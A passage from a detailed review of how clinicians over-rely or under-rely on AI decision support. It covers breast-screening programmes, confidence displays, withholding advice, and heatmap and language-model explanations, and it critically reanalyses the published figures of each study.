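Other research on groups is more encouraging. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment on child protection, cites studies in which groups with AI support made better and fairer decisions than individuals. Groups that discuss a case may benefit more than pairs in which one person is doing arithmetic.

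### Readers who arbitrate between a colleague and an AI

The closest medical equivalent is a study of British breast screening. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) used old mammograms from 50,000 women at two centres. They kept the original first reader's decision and replaced the second reader's with an AI's. When a case needed arbitration, two of 22 readers together reviewed the images, the AI's marks and the first reader's opinion, and decided whether to recall the woman.

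These pairs overruled 2,307 of the AI's 3,124 false recalls. They upheld the other 26%, which is a form of over-reliance, although at one of the centres the first reader may also have wanted to recall some of these women. The pairs also overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer, which in most cases was found only after the screening visit. Some of this apparent under-reliance was reasonable, because the AI had marked only the wrong place in 36 of the 84 women whose marks the researchers could check.

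After arbitration, the AI and one human reader did about as well as two human readers. But arbitration eliminated most of the AI's potential for finding cancers early. Either the AI or the first reader had flagged 32% of the cancers that later appeared between screening rounds, and arbitration reduced the share still marked for recall to 9%.

### The German prompt for a second look

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest study of a prompt, PRAIM, which covered 461,818 women and 119 radiologists in routine screening at 12 German sites. Two radiologists read each woman's mammogram independently, and each chose whether to use software with AI support. If either found the mammogram suspicious, a consensus conference decided whether to recall her.

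The software's AI tagged more than half of the mammograms "normal" in the worklist before radiologists read them. The software also had a "safety net" for the 1.5% that the AI rated highly suspicious. Radiologists read these without any marks, and an alert showed them the suspicious area only if they called the mammogram normal. They could then change their verdict or reject the alert.

The alert appeared for 2,233 of the 260,739 women in the AI group, and radiologists changed their verdict for 1,077 of them. The consensus conference recalled 541 of these women, and 204 of them had cancer. Eisemann and colleagues state that screening would otherwise have missed these cancers, though the other radiologist might have caught some. After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without it, while recalling slightly fewer women.

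Radiologists were not randomly assigned to use the AI. Some used the AI software to read the mammograms tagged "normal" and then switched to their usual software for the rest. The adjustment was meant to correct for this, but a randomised trial would have avoided the problem.

PRAIM measured detection, recalls and reading time, but not over-reliance. Radiologists rejected about half of the alerts, so they clearly weren't accepting them automatically, but nobody yet knows how many of the women whose alerts they rejected had cancer. Eisemann and colleagues argue that showing the alert only after a first judgement limits automation bias, but they acknowledge that the "normal" tag may exploit it.

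Among mammograms that the AI considered normal, the published counts show that radiologists in the AI group found 20 cancers in 154,891 women, or 0.13 per 1,000. In the control group they found 25 in 107,164, or 0.23 per 1,000. The lower rate could mean that the AI's "normal" tag led radiologists to miss cancers. But they recalled slightly more of these women in the AI group (12.3 per 1,000 against 10.8), which is evidence against careless reading. There were few cancers, and the radiologists chose which mammograms to read with AI, so over-reliance is possible but far from established.

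### The Swedish trial

MASAI, a Swedish trial, randomly assigned women to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that the AI sent mammograms with low or intermediate risk scores to one radiologist and those with high scores to two, and also supported the radiologists' decisions. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, and that the screen-reading workload was 44.2% lower with AI.

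*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the trial's final results, including interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last screening. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

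These results are good evidence that any over-reliance did not outweigh the AI's benefits. If radiologists had missed many cancers because the AI gave those cancers low scores, interval cancers should have risen. The results make an increase of more than about 18% unlikely.

But the over-reliance rate can't be inferred from MASAI, because the trial's totals combine any cancers missed because of the AI with those found thanks to it. The design also has a weakness, because when the AI wrongly gives a cancer a low score, only one radiologist reads the mammogram and there is no second reader to catch the mistake.

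### Second opinions when time is short

No published experiment seems to have tested whether a second opinion still reduces over-reliance under time pressure. The cockpit study comes closest because its co-pilots had other work to do, but it didn't compare them with co-pilots who had no other work. The screening programmes involved real workloads, but their published results don't compare busy sessions with quiet ones.

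Their effects on staff time are clearer:

| Design | Staff time |
|---|---|
| Second human reader on every case | About twice the reading time of one reader, plus arbitration |
| AI as second reader, with human arbitration (Warren and colleagues) | An estimated 36–44% less reading time than with two human readers |
| AI chooses between one and two readers (MASAI) | 44% less screen reading than with two human readers |
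| Prompt after one reader's normal verdict (PRAIM) | A median of 99 seconds for safety-net cases, against 30 for cases with no tag or alert |
| Second AI | No clinician's time to produce the opinion, but an unknown amount to weigh it |

Replacing the second reader with AI can reduce the average workload but add work at arbitration. At one of the British centres, it raised the number of arbitrations from 891 to 2,158. Each arbitration needs two people together, and Warren and colleagues assumed it takes five times as much staff time as a single reading. Across the study, 93% of arbitrated cases were in women without cancer. Arbiters with a long queue of such cases could easily develop alert fatigue.

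The total time that prompts add depends on how often they appear. In PRAIM, a prompt appeared for 0.9% of women. If each prompt added 69 seconds, the difference between the medians above, the extra reading came to about 43 hours, or 13 minutes for each of the 204 cancers. Recalls and consensus conferences would add to that.

de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, tested a much more frequent prompt in Scotland. After ordinary double reading had cleared a woman, an AI could still send her mammogram back for review. It did so for 1,345 of 10,889 women, and two or three clinicians then looked again. They recalled 55 women and found 11 more cancers. Going by the recorded review times, this took roughly two to three hours of staff time per cancer. Part of the difference from PRAIM is that these women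 had already been cleared by two readers, so fewer cancers remained to be found.

The reviewers dealt with 63% of the prompts within 30 seconds and found three of the 11 cancers in those quick reviews, so a fast second look can be useful. But de Vries and colleagues also simulated ways of using AI to cut the workload, and they acknowledge that these simulations assume workload does not affect how well people read.

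Second opinions on request add the least work, because clinicians ask only when they want one, but asking may be the first thing a busy clinician skips. In the film-review experiment, only a little over a third of participants ever asked, even though they just had to click a button. Asking would be harder for a doctor on a crowded ward, who would have to interrupt a colleague.

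## Showing the AI's confidence, or withholding its advice

A confidence display shows the AI's confidence in each answer as a number, a colour or a phrase. This should make it easier for clinicians to decide which answers to check when they have no time to ask a colleague. Designers can also hide the answers that seem most likely to mislead.

### What a confidence display has to get right

The first requirement is calibration, which means that the AI's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose two AIs each mark 100 answers as "90% sure", but the calibrated one is right on 90 of them and the overconfident one on 70. A doctor who would make 20 errors alone on the same cases would make 10 by following the calibrated AI and 30 by following the overconfident one. Both AIs show the same 90%, so the doctor can't tell from the screen which one is overconfident.

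To help people decide which cases to check, an AI's confidence has to be lower on wrong answers than on right ones, as well as calibrated. An AI that is right on 90% of cases could show "90%" on every one and be perfectly calibrated, but nobody could use that to tell which answers are more likely to be wrong.

Even then, the doctor may have information that the AI lacks. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) shows that calibration alone is not enough to determine whether to follow the human or the AI. The calibrated AI's ten errors might all involve patients whose medical history, unavailable to the AI, points to a different diagnosis. The 90% figure would then be accurate across the whole group but far too high for those ten patients.

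Clinicians also have to understand what the number refers to. A score of 87 out of 100 could mean an 87% chance of disease, or it could mean the AI is 87% confident that the scan is normal, which leaves at most a 13% chance of disease.

Or the developers may have trained the AI on a set of patients of whom half had the disease. If 87% of the patients with this score in that set were ill, the odds of disease were 87 to 13, or about 6.7 to 1. In a clinic where only 5% of patients have the disease, the odds before the scan are 1 to 19, and the same score gives:

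6.7 × 1/19 ≈ 0.35, which is a 26% chance of disease

Developers sometimes rescale scores as well. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, adjusted their AI's scores for three lung and heart conditions so that 50 always marked the line between a negative and a positive diagnosis. A score of 50 therefore did not necessarily mean a 50% chance of disease.

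A busy clinician is unlikely to work out what complex information about an AI's confidence means. *Responsible Integration of AI in Cancer Genomics* (2026) warns that clinicians may ignore information about uncertainty if it is too complex, and treat the AI's output as simply correct or incorrect.

### How clinicians respond to the AI's confidence

In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025) asked 28 American clinicians who work in breast care to classify ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant. The clinicians first worked alone, then saw suggestions from an AI that was 81% accurate, and then also saw its probability for each diagnosis. When the highest probability was below 90%, they agreed with the AI slightly less than when they saw no probabilities and took longer to decide, which is roughly what a confidence display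 should achieve.

The researchers also report that high confidence lowered accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, which they attribute to over-reliance. This finding is doubtful because they give p = 0.020 for that small fall and p = 0.675 for a much larger fall of 8.7 points at low confidence. Those figures imply standard errors of about 0.6 and 21 points, an implausible difference within one experiment. If the two p-values were swapped by mistake, both standard errors would be just under 4 points, and the only clear fall in accuracy would be at low confidence. That fall may have occurred because the AI was unsure about images that people also found difficult.

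*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023, revised 2025) reports a much larger experiment, in which 227 radiologists assessed chest X-rays with and without an AI's probability for each abnormality. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists could see its probabilities, they moved their own estimates towards them, but on average they became no more accurate. Probabilities close to zero made them more accurate, while those in the middle of the range, where the AI was unsure, made them less accurate.

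To explain this, the researchers estimated how radiologists combined the two sources. Their equation uses log odds, the logarithm of the chance that an abnormality is present divided by the chance that it is absent. Leaving out a constant, it is:

final log odds = 0.26 × AI's evidence + 0.87 × log odds from the radiologist's own reading

The AI's evidence is the difference between the log odds it gives a patient and the log odds for an average patient. Radiologists gave this evidence far too little weight, since correctly combining two independent sources means giving each a weight of 1. They also treated it as independent of their own evidence, even though both came largely from the same X-ray.

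Suppose 10% of patients have an abnormality, a radiologist puts this patient's chance at 10%, and the AI shows 40%. The equation raises the radiologist's estimate to about 19%. But the AI's figure may be based on a faint shadow that the radiologist has already examined and dismissed. In that case the estimate should hardly change, because raising it to 19% would count the shadow twice.

Agarwal and colleagues calculated that ignoring this overlap would push radiologists in the wrong direction in about a fifth of assessments. They measured error as distance from the consensus of five specialists, and the average error was 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1.

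| How radiologists would respond if they ignored the overlap | Share of assessments | Change in error with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Right direction, and no further than they should | 24.7% | −0.111 |
| Right direction, but too far | 53.8% | +0.033 |
| Wrong direction | 21.5% | +0.043 |

When weighted by their shares, the gains and losses almost exactly cancel out. So radiologists can under-rely on an AI overall and still let it mislead them in many cases.

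Agarwal and colleagues compared showing the AI's probabilities with using no AI, so their experiment does not show whether a probability is better than a plain "present" or "absent". *Engaging with AI* (2025) comes closer to testing that, because people used the AI first without a display of its confidence and then with one. With the display, they followed its right suggestions more and its wrong ones less. However, the display always came second, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

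In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians checked an AI's outlines of diseased tissue with and without a display of its uncertainty. The display raised their trust in the outlines from 3.2 to 3.8 out of five and cut the average review from 45 seconds to 39. They may have saved time by going straight to the doubtful areas or by checking less, and the trust ratings don't show which.

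*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) reports an experiment in which people felt less confident in their decisions when a forecast included its uncertainty. Their confidence had no detectable connection with how well they did.

### A warning that clinicians did not always heed

A 2023 experiment on knee injuries shows that clinicians can follow wrong AI advice even when the display marks it as doubtful. Forty clinicians from 20 hospitals looked for tears in the anterior cruciate ligament on 200 MRI scans, once with an AI and once without, in random order and two weeks apart. The AI's diagnosis appeared with a colour and a confidence figure based on how often similar outputs were right on 2,273 other scans. The researchers also showed participants examples of the AI's errors and warned them about low-confidence diagnoses.

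The AI raised average accuracy from 87% to 96%. It was wrong in about 9% of readings, and in 24% of those, clinicians who had been right on their own switched to a wrong answer. These switches were most common when the display showed 25% confidence. If the AI was choosing only between a torn and an intact ligament, "tear, 25%" meant that an intact ligament was three times as likely, so the clinician should have leaned towards no tear.

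The researchers interviewed 20 of the clinicians afterwards, and all denied that the AI had misled them. However, everyone who used the AI saw its confidence, so more of them might have followed the wrong advice without the display.

### Confidence from language models

A language model gives a radiologist a written argument as well as an answer. Jiyoung Song and colleagues tested this kind of help with ten readers and 100 chest cases, according to AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*. Readers first worked alone. In a second session, they had help from one of two randomly assigned models, according to RT Medical's *Expertise is what separates help from trap*. One used GPT-5 with radiologists' written descriptions of the images and was right in 76% of cases. The other used the older GPT-4o with the images and was right in 27%.

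Readers used the advice well more often when the model's confidence was higher (odds ratio 3.82) and when they had more expertise in the type of case (2.06). Greater expertise also cut the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion by almost half, while a better-written rationale raised those odds.

The 3.82 is not evidence that displaying confidence helps, because the researchers randomised which model readers used but not how confident the model was. A model's confident answers are probably right more often, and correct advice is easier to use well. To measure the effect of the display, researchers would have to show the same answers with and without the confidence score.

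Language models differ in how far their stated confidence can be trusted. RadLE 2.0, a 2026 test from Ashoka University in India, gave 200 radiology cases to 16 models and a panel of radiologists. Each had to rate its confidence from 0 to 4 and could answer "I don't know". A confident correct answer earned full marks, a confident wrong answer lost the same number, and "I don't know" scored zero. The radiologists scored 989 out of 2,000 and the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*.

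Under this scoring, a model that answers every case with full confidence and gets 120 right and 80 wrong earns 400 points. If it answered "I don't know" in 50 of the 80 cases it got wrong, it would earn 900 points with the same number of correct diagnoses. Several models would have scored much better by abstaining more often. Google's Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model, with accuracy close to the radiologists', but it did not have the highest score once confidence was counted. Many open-weight and specialised medical models answered nearly everything and were often wrong with medium or high confidence.

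*Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) cites similar evidence that a model can be good at diagnosis but poor at recognising when to abstain. It also treats asking for missing patient information and passing the case to a clinician as separate alternatives to answering. Much medical software does neither. A radiologist interviewed for *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* complained, "The software will never say that it doesn't know."

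A hospital therefore can't assume that a model is right 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence. It would have to compare the model's reported confidence with its accuracy on the hospital's own cases, and repeat the check after each update.

### Hiding advice that is likely to mislead

If clinicians follow doubtful advice despite a warning, the software could hide it. Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I stay or should I show?*, give a general rule for deciding when to do this:

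value of showing the advice = error rate without it − error rate with it

Suppose clinicians get 20% of one kind of case wrong on their own and 12% wrong with the AI. The value of showing the advice is 8 percentage points, so the software should show it. If they get 20% of another kind wrong on their own and 26% wrong with the AI, the value is −6 points and the software should hide the advice. Estimating these rates requires many decisions with and without the AI, and a hospital that estimates them badly could do worse than if it never showed the advice. In two experiments on non-medical tasks, people did at least as well when a learned version of this rule determined when they saw the advice as when they decided for themselves.

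The researchers in the knee experiment had proposed a similar rule. For each level of the AI's raw output, which ran from 0 to 1, they estimated how likely the advice was to correct a clinician's mistake and how likely it was to mislead a clinician who was right. Misleading was more likely than correcting between about 0.10 and 0.88, so the rule hides the advice in that range, which covered 16 of the 200 scans. The range started at 0.03 for specialists and 0.13 for doctors without training in sports medicine, so software could apply a different rule to each group.

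The researchers estimated that this would cut negative consultations by 42%, from 132 to 77, while losing only 3% of the AI's corrections. But total errors would fall only from 290 to 265 in 8,000 readings, raising accuracy from 96.4% to 96.7%.

The study did not test the rule prospectively, and no clinician in the experiment worked with it. For each case where the rule would have hidden the AI's advice, the study substituted the answer that the same clinician had given without AI. It also derived the rule and estimated its benefit from the same scans and clinicians, which tends to make a rule look better than it would on new cases.

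The substitution assumes that people who know the AI has withheld its advice behave as if there were no AI. Jabbour and colleagues tested this with 259 American hospital clinicians. Each worked through nine written cases of acute respiratory failure, a dangerous breathing problem, and decided whether to treat pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. The first three cases came without AI. In the other six, one group saw all of the AI's scores, while the other saw a message that the model "defers to you" in place of the wrong scores.

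Clinicians made the right treatment decision 62% of the time without AI, but only 50% of the time when they saw a wrong AI score. Hiding the wrong scores restored part of the lost accuracy. But clinicians were then significantly more likely to leave patients who needed treatment untreated than when they worked without AI, especially if they had never used AI in their practice.

The participants had all ticked a box confirming that a hidden score might be positive or negative, and the form asked them about each condition separately. Some may still have taken a hidden score to mean that nothing was wrong, as a reader might with an unmarked mammogram. Jabbour and colleagues note that undertreating these patients may be more dangerous than overtreating them.

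The experiment also tested this approach under unusually favorable conditions. The researchers used the correct diagnoses to choose which scores to hide, so they hid every wrong score, and only about 11% of the hidden scores were right. Software in real use doesn't have the correct diagnoses, and a rule that hid low-confidence scores would still show the AI's most confident errors.

Agarwal and colleagues calculate that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who does not see its answer, because the radiologists in their study combined the AI's probabilities with their own judgement poorly. Radiologists could not over-rely on advice they never saw, but nobody would check the AI's answers in the cases it handled alone.

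### Recommendations in emergency care

Designers can also withhold the recommendation in every case and use the AI only to organise the information. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared this with full recommendations under a deadline. Thirty-five surgeons, emergency doctors and other clinicians decided whether injured children needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. In each of 12 cases, they heard a report lasting about a minute and a half, then had 30 seconds to finish deciding.

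In three cases the participants had no AI. In another three, a screen organised the findings as they came in and highlighted abnormal ones. In the other six, the same screen also gave a risk level and a recommendation for each decision at the end of the report. The AI was a simulation, and a quarter of its recommendations were deliberately wrong.

With recommendations, the odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high as without AI (plausible range 1.2 to 2.7). With organised information alone, they were 1.26 times as high (0.8 to 2.0), which could be due to chance. The difference between recommendations and information alone could also be due to chance, so these results don't establish that recommendations work better.

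| | Correct recommendation | Wrong recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| All decisions | 306 | 102 |
| Moved on before it appeared | 103 | 31 |
| Already had the right answer and kept it | 88 | 29 |
| Already had the wrong answer and kept it | 51 | 26 |
| Changed a wrong answer to the right one | 15 | 1 |

Participants submitted a wrong answer in 34 of the 71 cases where they saw a wrong recommendation. That 48% rate overstates over-reliance, because in 26 of those 34 cases they had chosen the wrong answer before the recommendation appeared. Only two participants switched from right to wrong, and another six gave their first answer after seeing the recommendation. Under-reliance was the bigger problem, since participants kept a wrong answer 51 times despite a correct recommendation and fixed it only 15 times.

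So few corrections are unlikely to explain the whole benefit. Final answers that participants chose before the end of the report were right 64% of the time in the recommendation cases and 55% of the time with information alone, although the screens were identical up to that point. The 64% excludes people who later corrected a mistake, which explains part of the gap. The rest may be due to chance or an easier mix of cases, so the odds ratio of 1.8 may well overstate the recommendations' effect.

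The timing of the recommendation probably limited both its harm and its benefit. Most participants had made up their minds before it arrived, which made this close to an AI-second workflow. In a third of decisions, they had moved on without seeing it. More participants would see an earlier recommendation, but the AI would have less information to base it on, and it could anchor them more strongly. The experiment had no version without a countdown, so it shows how clinicians used the AI under time pressure but not whether the pressure changed how they used it.

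### Colour codes and hidden advice on a busy shift

Emergency doctors who helped design that screen disagreed about how much it should show. In a survey of 19 physicians, 15 wanted to see the patient's probability of needing the treatment. But in interviews, some doctors found risk levels hard to interpret and preferred a plain recommendation. One wondered whether "medium risk" meant the AI was recommending the treatment.

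Showing the AI's confidence as a colour makes it quicker to read, but a clinician in a hurry may accept a green answer without looking at the scan. Whether that is safe depends on how many of the AI's errors are marked green. Suppose an AI marks 900 of 1,000 cases green, of which 18 are wrong, and 100 amber, of which 40 are wrong. A clinician who has time to check only the amber cases can catch up to 40 of the 58 errors. If the colours were unrelated to accuracy, the 100 amber cases would include only about six errors, and the other 52 would be marked green.

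A colour warning does not necessarily slow people down, either. In the knee experiment, readings took an average of 9.4 seconds with the AI and its coloured display, compared with 14.0 seconds without. Doctors without training in sports medicine sped up most, from 16.1 seconds to 8.9, and the AI also misled them most often. Rezaeian's participants took longer when the AI's confidence was low, but they were not working under pressure. On a busy shift, a clinician might not have time to slow down when the AI's confidence is low.

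Withholding advice adds no step to the workflow and should add little time. If the AI saves 4.6 seconds per scan, withholding its advice on 16 of 200 scans would add a little over a minute. The greater danger is that clinicians get no help with the cases that are hardest for the software, and may not notice that these cases need more time. Jabbour and colleagues found that clinicians missed necessary treatments in this situation, but did not test whether a deadline would lead to more missed treatments.

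## Explanations and heatmaps

A confidence display doesn't show why the AI gave its answer, so some designers add an explanation. If the explanation shows that the AI relied on the wrong part of a scan or misread a blood test, the clinician can reject the answer. But an explanation can also make a wrong answer more convincing, and experiments with medical staff have found both effects.

### Kinds of explanation

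For images, a common explanation is a saliency map, a heatmap that marks the areas which most influenced the AI's output. Many are made with a method called Grad-CAM. An AI that reads images contains many pattern detectors, each of which responds more strongly to some parts of an image than to others. Grad-CAM weights each detector by how much the AI's score for a diagnosis would rise if that detector responded slightly more. It then adds up the weighted responses at each point in the image and colours the points with the highest totals red. The heatmap shows which areas raised the score for the diagnosis, but not why they raised it.

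Software can also draw a box around a suspicious area, which is quicker to take in. It can show images of earlier patients whom doctors have diagnosed with the condition the AI suggests, so that the clinician can compare them with the new patient's. A program that calculates a risk score might list the factors that raised or lowered it. Language models produce explanations in ordinary prose.

If an AI diagnoses pneumonia from a chest X-ray but its heatmap is red over a pacemaker instead of the lungs, a doctor who notices has a good reason to ignore the diagnosis. A heatmap is less likely to help when the AI has missed something, because a missed cancer may have no colour over it.

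Misleading written explanations can be harder to recognize. Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, give the example of a language model that diagnoses a heart attack and cites a change in the patient's electrocardiogram. The explanation would sound just as authoritative if the patient had pericarditis, an inflammation around the heart that can cause the same change.

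Clinicians generally want explanations but don't necessarily benefit from them. Wysocki, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, asked 23 people who treat cancer patients to decide whether ten invented patients with COVID-19 needed to be in hospital. They had a risk score to help them, and for the last five patients they also saw which factors had contributed to it. Twenty of the 23 had said they wanted this information, but it did not detectably improve their trust in the score or their understanding of it.

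The researchers concluded that explanations reduced automation bias but made some participants too ready to accept advice that matched their own view. The evidence for the reduction is weak because participants saw only one wrong recommendation with an explanation and one without, each for a different patient.

### A large benefit in mammography

The most favourable result comes from Filippo Pesapane and colleagues at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan, who measured the 36% rate of automation bias cited in the measurement section. AuntMinnieEurope reported that six breast radiologists read the same 200 mammograms three times, with at least a month between sessions. They first worked alone, then with an AI's rating of how suspicious each image looked, and finally with the rating and a Grad-CAM heatmap. The researchers had moved 30% of the AI's ratings up or down by one category without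 telling the radiologists.

Half of the altered cases used an AI-first workflow and the other half AI-second.

| | Rating only | Rating and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| AI-first: followed the altered rating | 65 of 180 (36.1%) | 32 of 180 (17.8%) |
| AI-second: changed a correct answer towards the altered rating | 61 of 180 (33.9%) | 31 of 180 (17.2%) |

The heatmaps appear to have halved both kinds of error. The radiologists were still using the AI. Their accuracy on cases the researchers had not altered was 86.2% alone and 90.1% with the AI and heatmaps.

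The least experienced radiologists improved most. They followed 41.7% of the altered ratings without heatmaps and 20.0% with them, while the rate among the most experienced fell from 30.0% to about 17%. But each experience group had only two people, so one unusual radiologist could have produced much of the difference between groups.

A more serious problem is that the heatmaps always came in the last session. By then the radiologists had seen every mammogram twice and had spent a session with an AI that was wrong in 30% of cases. They might have followed the AI less in the last session even without heatmaps. If half of them had used heatmaps in the second session and the other half in the third, the researchers could have separated the effect of the heatmaps from the effect of practice.

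The heatmaps may also have been unusually helpful because the researchers created the errors by changing the AI's rating, while the heatmap presumably still came from its original analysis. If the AI had considered a breast normal and the researchers raised the rating, the heatmap might have shown little to justify the higher rating. When an AI makes a real mistake, the rating and the heatmap come from the same faulty analysis, so they are less likely to contradict each other.

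### A discrepancy in the reported odds ratio

The size of the benefit is also uncertain because two of the published figures don't match. The counts for AI-first give an odds ratio of about 0.38:

(32 / 148) / (65 / 115) ≈ 0.38

The researchers instead report an adjusted odds ratio of 0.56, with a plausible range of 0.44 to 0.71. That ratio would lower 36.1% to about 24%, not 17.8%.

Statistical adjustment seems unlikely to have had this effect on the odds ratio, because every radiologist read the same mammograms in every session. A model that allows for differences between radiologists and between cases would normally move the odds ratio further from 1, which here means below 0.38.

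Comparing each decision with the same radiologist's earlier decision on the same case doesn't explain the discrepancy either. The odds ratio for that comparison would be the number of altered ratings that radiologists followed only with heatmaps, divided by the number they followed only without them. Given the counts, it can be at most 32 / 65, or 0.49.

On the logarithmic scale used for odds ratios, the reported range is only about half as wide as 360 decisions would normally produce. The statistical model may therefore have included other decisions, such as those on unaltered cases. Both odds ratios favour heatmaps, but a hospital should not count on over-reliance falling by half.

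### Explanations that made errors more persuasive

Khanna and colleagues got a much less favourable result from a larger experiment. They asked 257 Chinese medical students in their clinical years to choose medicines for 15 patients described in writing. For each patient, students divided 100 points among five medicines according to how likely each was to be right. They then saw advice from GPT-4o, a language model that was right about 73% of the time, and divided the points again. About half of the students, chosen at random, also saw the model's reasoning. Students earned more money for giving more points to the right medicine.

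| Average points on the right medicine after advice | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 87.4 | 93.7 |
| AI wrong | 14.3 | 9.4 |
| AI right, student wrong at first | 74.6 | 88.4 |
| AI wrong, student right at first | 35.7 | 21.3 |

Explanations raised the points students gave the right medicine by 6.3 when the AI was right and lowered them by 4.9 when it was wrong. When the AI was wrong and the student had been right at first, the drop was 14.4 points. These are the cases that can become negative consultations. Wrong advice was already a large problem for these students without explanations, leaving them with only 35.7 points on the right medicine.

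To explain the pattern, Khanna and colleagues treat an explanation as extra weight on whatever the AI recommends:

new weight = first estimate × strength of the advice × persuasiveness of the explanation

Suppose a student gives 40 points to medicine A, 30 to medicine B and 30 to the other three combined. An AI that is right 73% of the time recommends B. If its errors fall equally on the four wrong medicines, the student should multiply B's points by 0.73 / (0.27 / 4), or about 10.8. Rescaled to a total of 100, B then has 82 points and A has 10. If a persuasive explanation leads the student to double B's points again before rescaling, B rises to 90 and A falls to 6.

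The explanation adds eight points to the right answer when B is the right medicine and removes four when A is. The doubling would be useful if explanations were more persuasive when the AI was right, but the researchers assume in their model that a language model's explanations are equally persuasive for right and wrong answers. Explanations also made students more certain of their answers when the AI was wrong.

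Khanna and colleagues concluded that explanations were more harmful when the AI also showed a probability for each of its two leading choices. When the advice was wrong, explanations lowered students' scores by 6.6 points if they saw probabilities and by 3.1 if they saw a single recommendation. But the standard error of the difference between those two effects is about 3.2 points, so the difference could easily be chance. Students who saw both probabilities and explanations still gave the right medicine slightly more points after wrong advice than students who saw a single recommendation without an explanation (11.6 against 10.4).

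### Higher accuracy with more over-reliance

Although explanations made the AI's errors more damaging, they improved the students' overall performance. The AI was right much more often than it was wrong, so the net effect was:

0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 4.9 ≈ +3.3 percentage points

We can see how both can be true by treating the average points as the share of decisions that students get right. Out of 1,000 decisions, the AI gets 730 right and 270 wrong. Without explanations, students make 92 mistakes when the AI is right and 231 when it is wrong. With explanations, they make 46 and 245. Explanations therefore add about 14 mistakes when the AI is wrong but prevent 46 when it is right.

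If the two effects stayed the same with a better or worse AI, the break-even accuracy, *p*, would be the point where the gains and losses cancel out:

*p* × 6.3 = (1 − *p*) × 4.9

*p* = 4.9 / (6.3 + 4.9) ≈ 0.44

Explanations would therefore improve average accuracy as long as the AI was right in more than about 44% of cases. Almost any AI a hospital would consider buying should be right more often than that. A hospital would keep explanations if it judged them by overall accuracy, but remove them if it wanted to reduce over-reliance.

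The choice also depends on which mistakes do more harm. At 73% accuracy, explanations would do more harm than good only if the extra mistakes were more than about three and a half times as harmful as the ones explanations prevent. That could happen if the AI's errors tended to involve dangerous drugs.

The 44% figure probably makes explanations look too attractive for experts. A specialist who is usually right has less to gain from a persuasive AI than a student does, and more to lose. When students were right at first and the AI agreed, an explanation added only 0.6 points, because there was little left to gain. When they were right at first and the AI was wrong, an explanation took away 14.4 points. For these decisions alone, the AI would have to be right 96% of the time (14.4 / 15) for explanations to break even.

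Khanna and colleagues estimate that software would do better if it explained its advice only to less competent users, or only when the AI was very confident, but no student in the experiment used such software. Explaining advice only when the AI was very confident would also add explanations to its most confident mistakes.

*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a study that tested explanations only on cases where the advice was correct, so it could not have detected any of these harms. The researchers acknowledge this limitation.

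### Biased software

An explanation should be especially useful if an AI makes the same kind of mistake repeatedly. For example, an AI might learn to diagnose heart failure from a feature of an X-ray that has nothing to do with the heart. A heatmap could reveal the mistake to a doctor who knows which parts of the X-ray matter for the diagnosis.

In a 2023 study, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan gave clinicians at hospitals in 13 American states nine written cases of acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays. According to The Hospitalist, they randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see AI predictions with explanations and 231 to see them without. A summary on AHRQ PSNet, the US health agency's patient-safety site, says that each clinician saw six AI predictions and that three cases involved systematic bias.

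Inside Precision Medicine's *Clinicians struggle to spot biases in AI diagnostic model despite explanatory data* reports that clinicians' baseline accuracy of 73% rose by 2.9 percentage points with an unbiased AI, and by 4.4 points when it also gave explanations. A biased AI lowered accuracy significantly, even though the explanations showed that it was using irrelevant information.

One reason, Jabbour suggests in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, is that a clinician has to understand what the explanation means. A doctor who sees a heatmap highlight an odd part of an X-ray in red might conclude that the AI is unreliable, or that it has found something the doctor can't see. The second conclusion is reasonable if the doctor has heard that AI can detect subtle signs of disease.

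This may partly explain why heatmaps seemed to work much better in Milan. Breast radiologists read mammograms every day and can judge whether a red patch covers anything suspicious. Many hospital clinicians have much less training in reading X-rays. The Milan experiment also altered individual ratings at random or nearly so, whereas a biased AI can make an irrelevant feature look like a consistent sign of disease.

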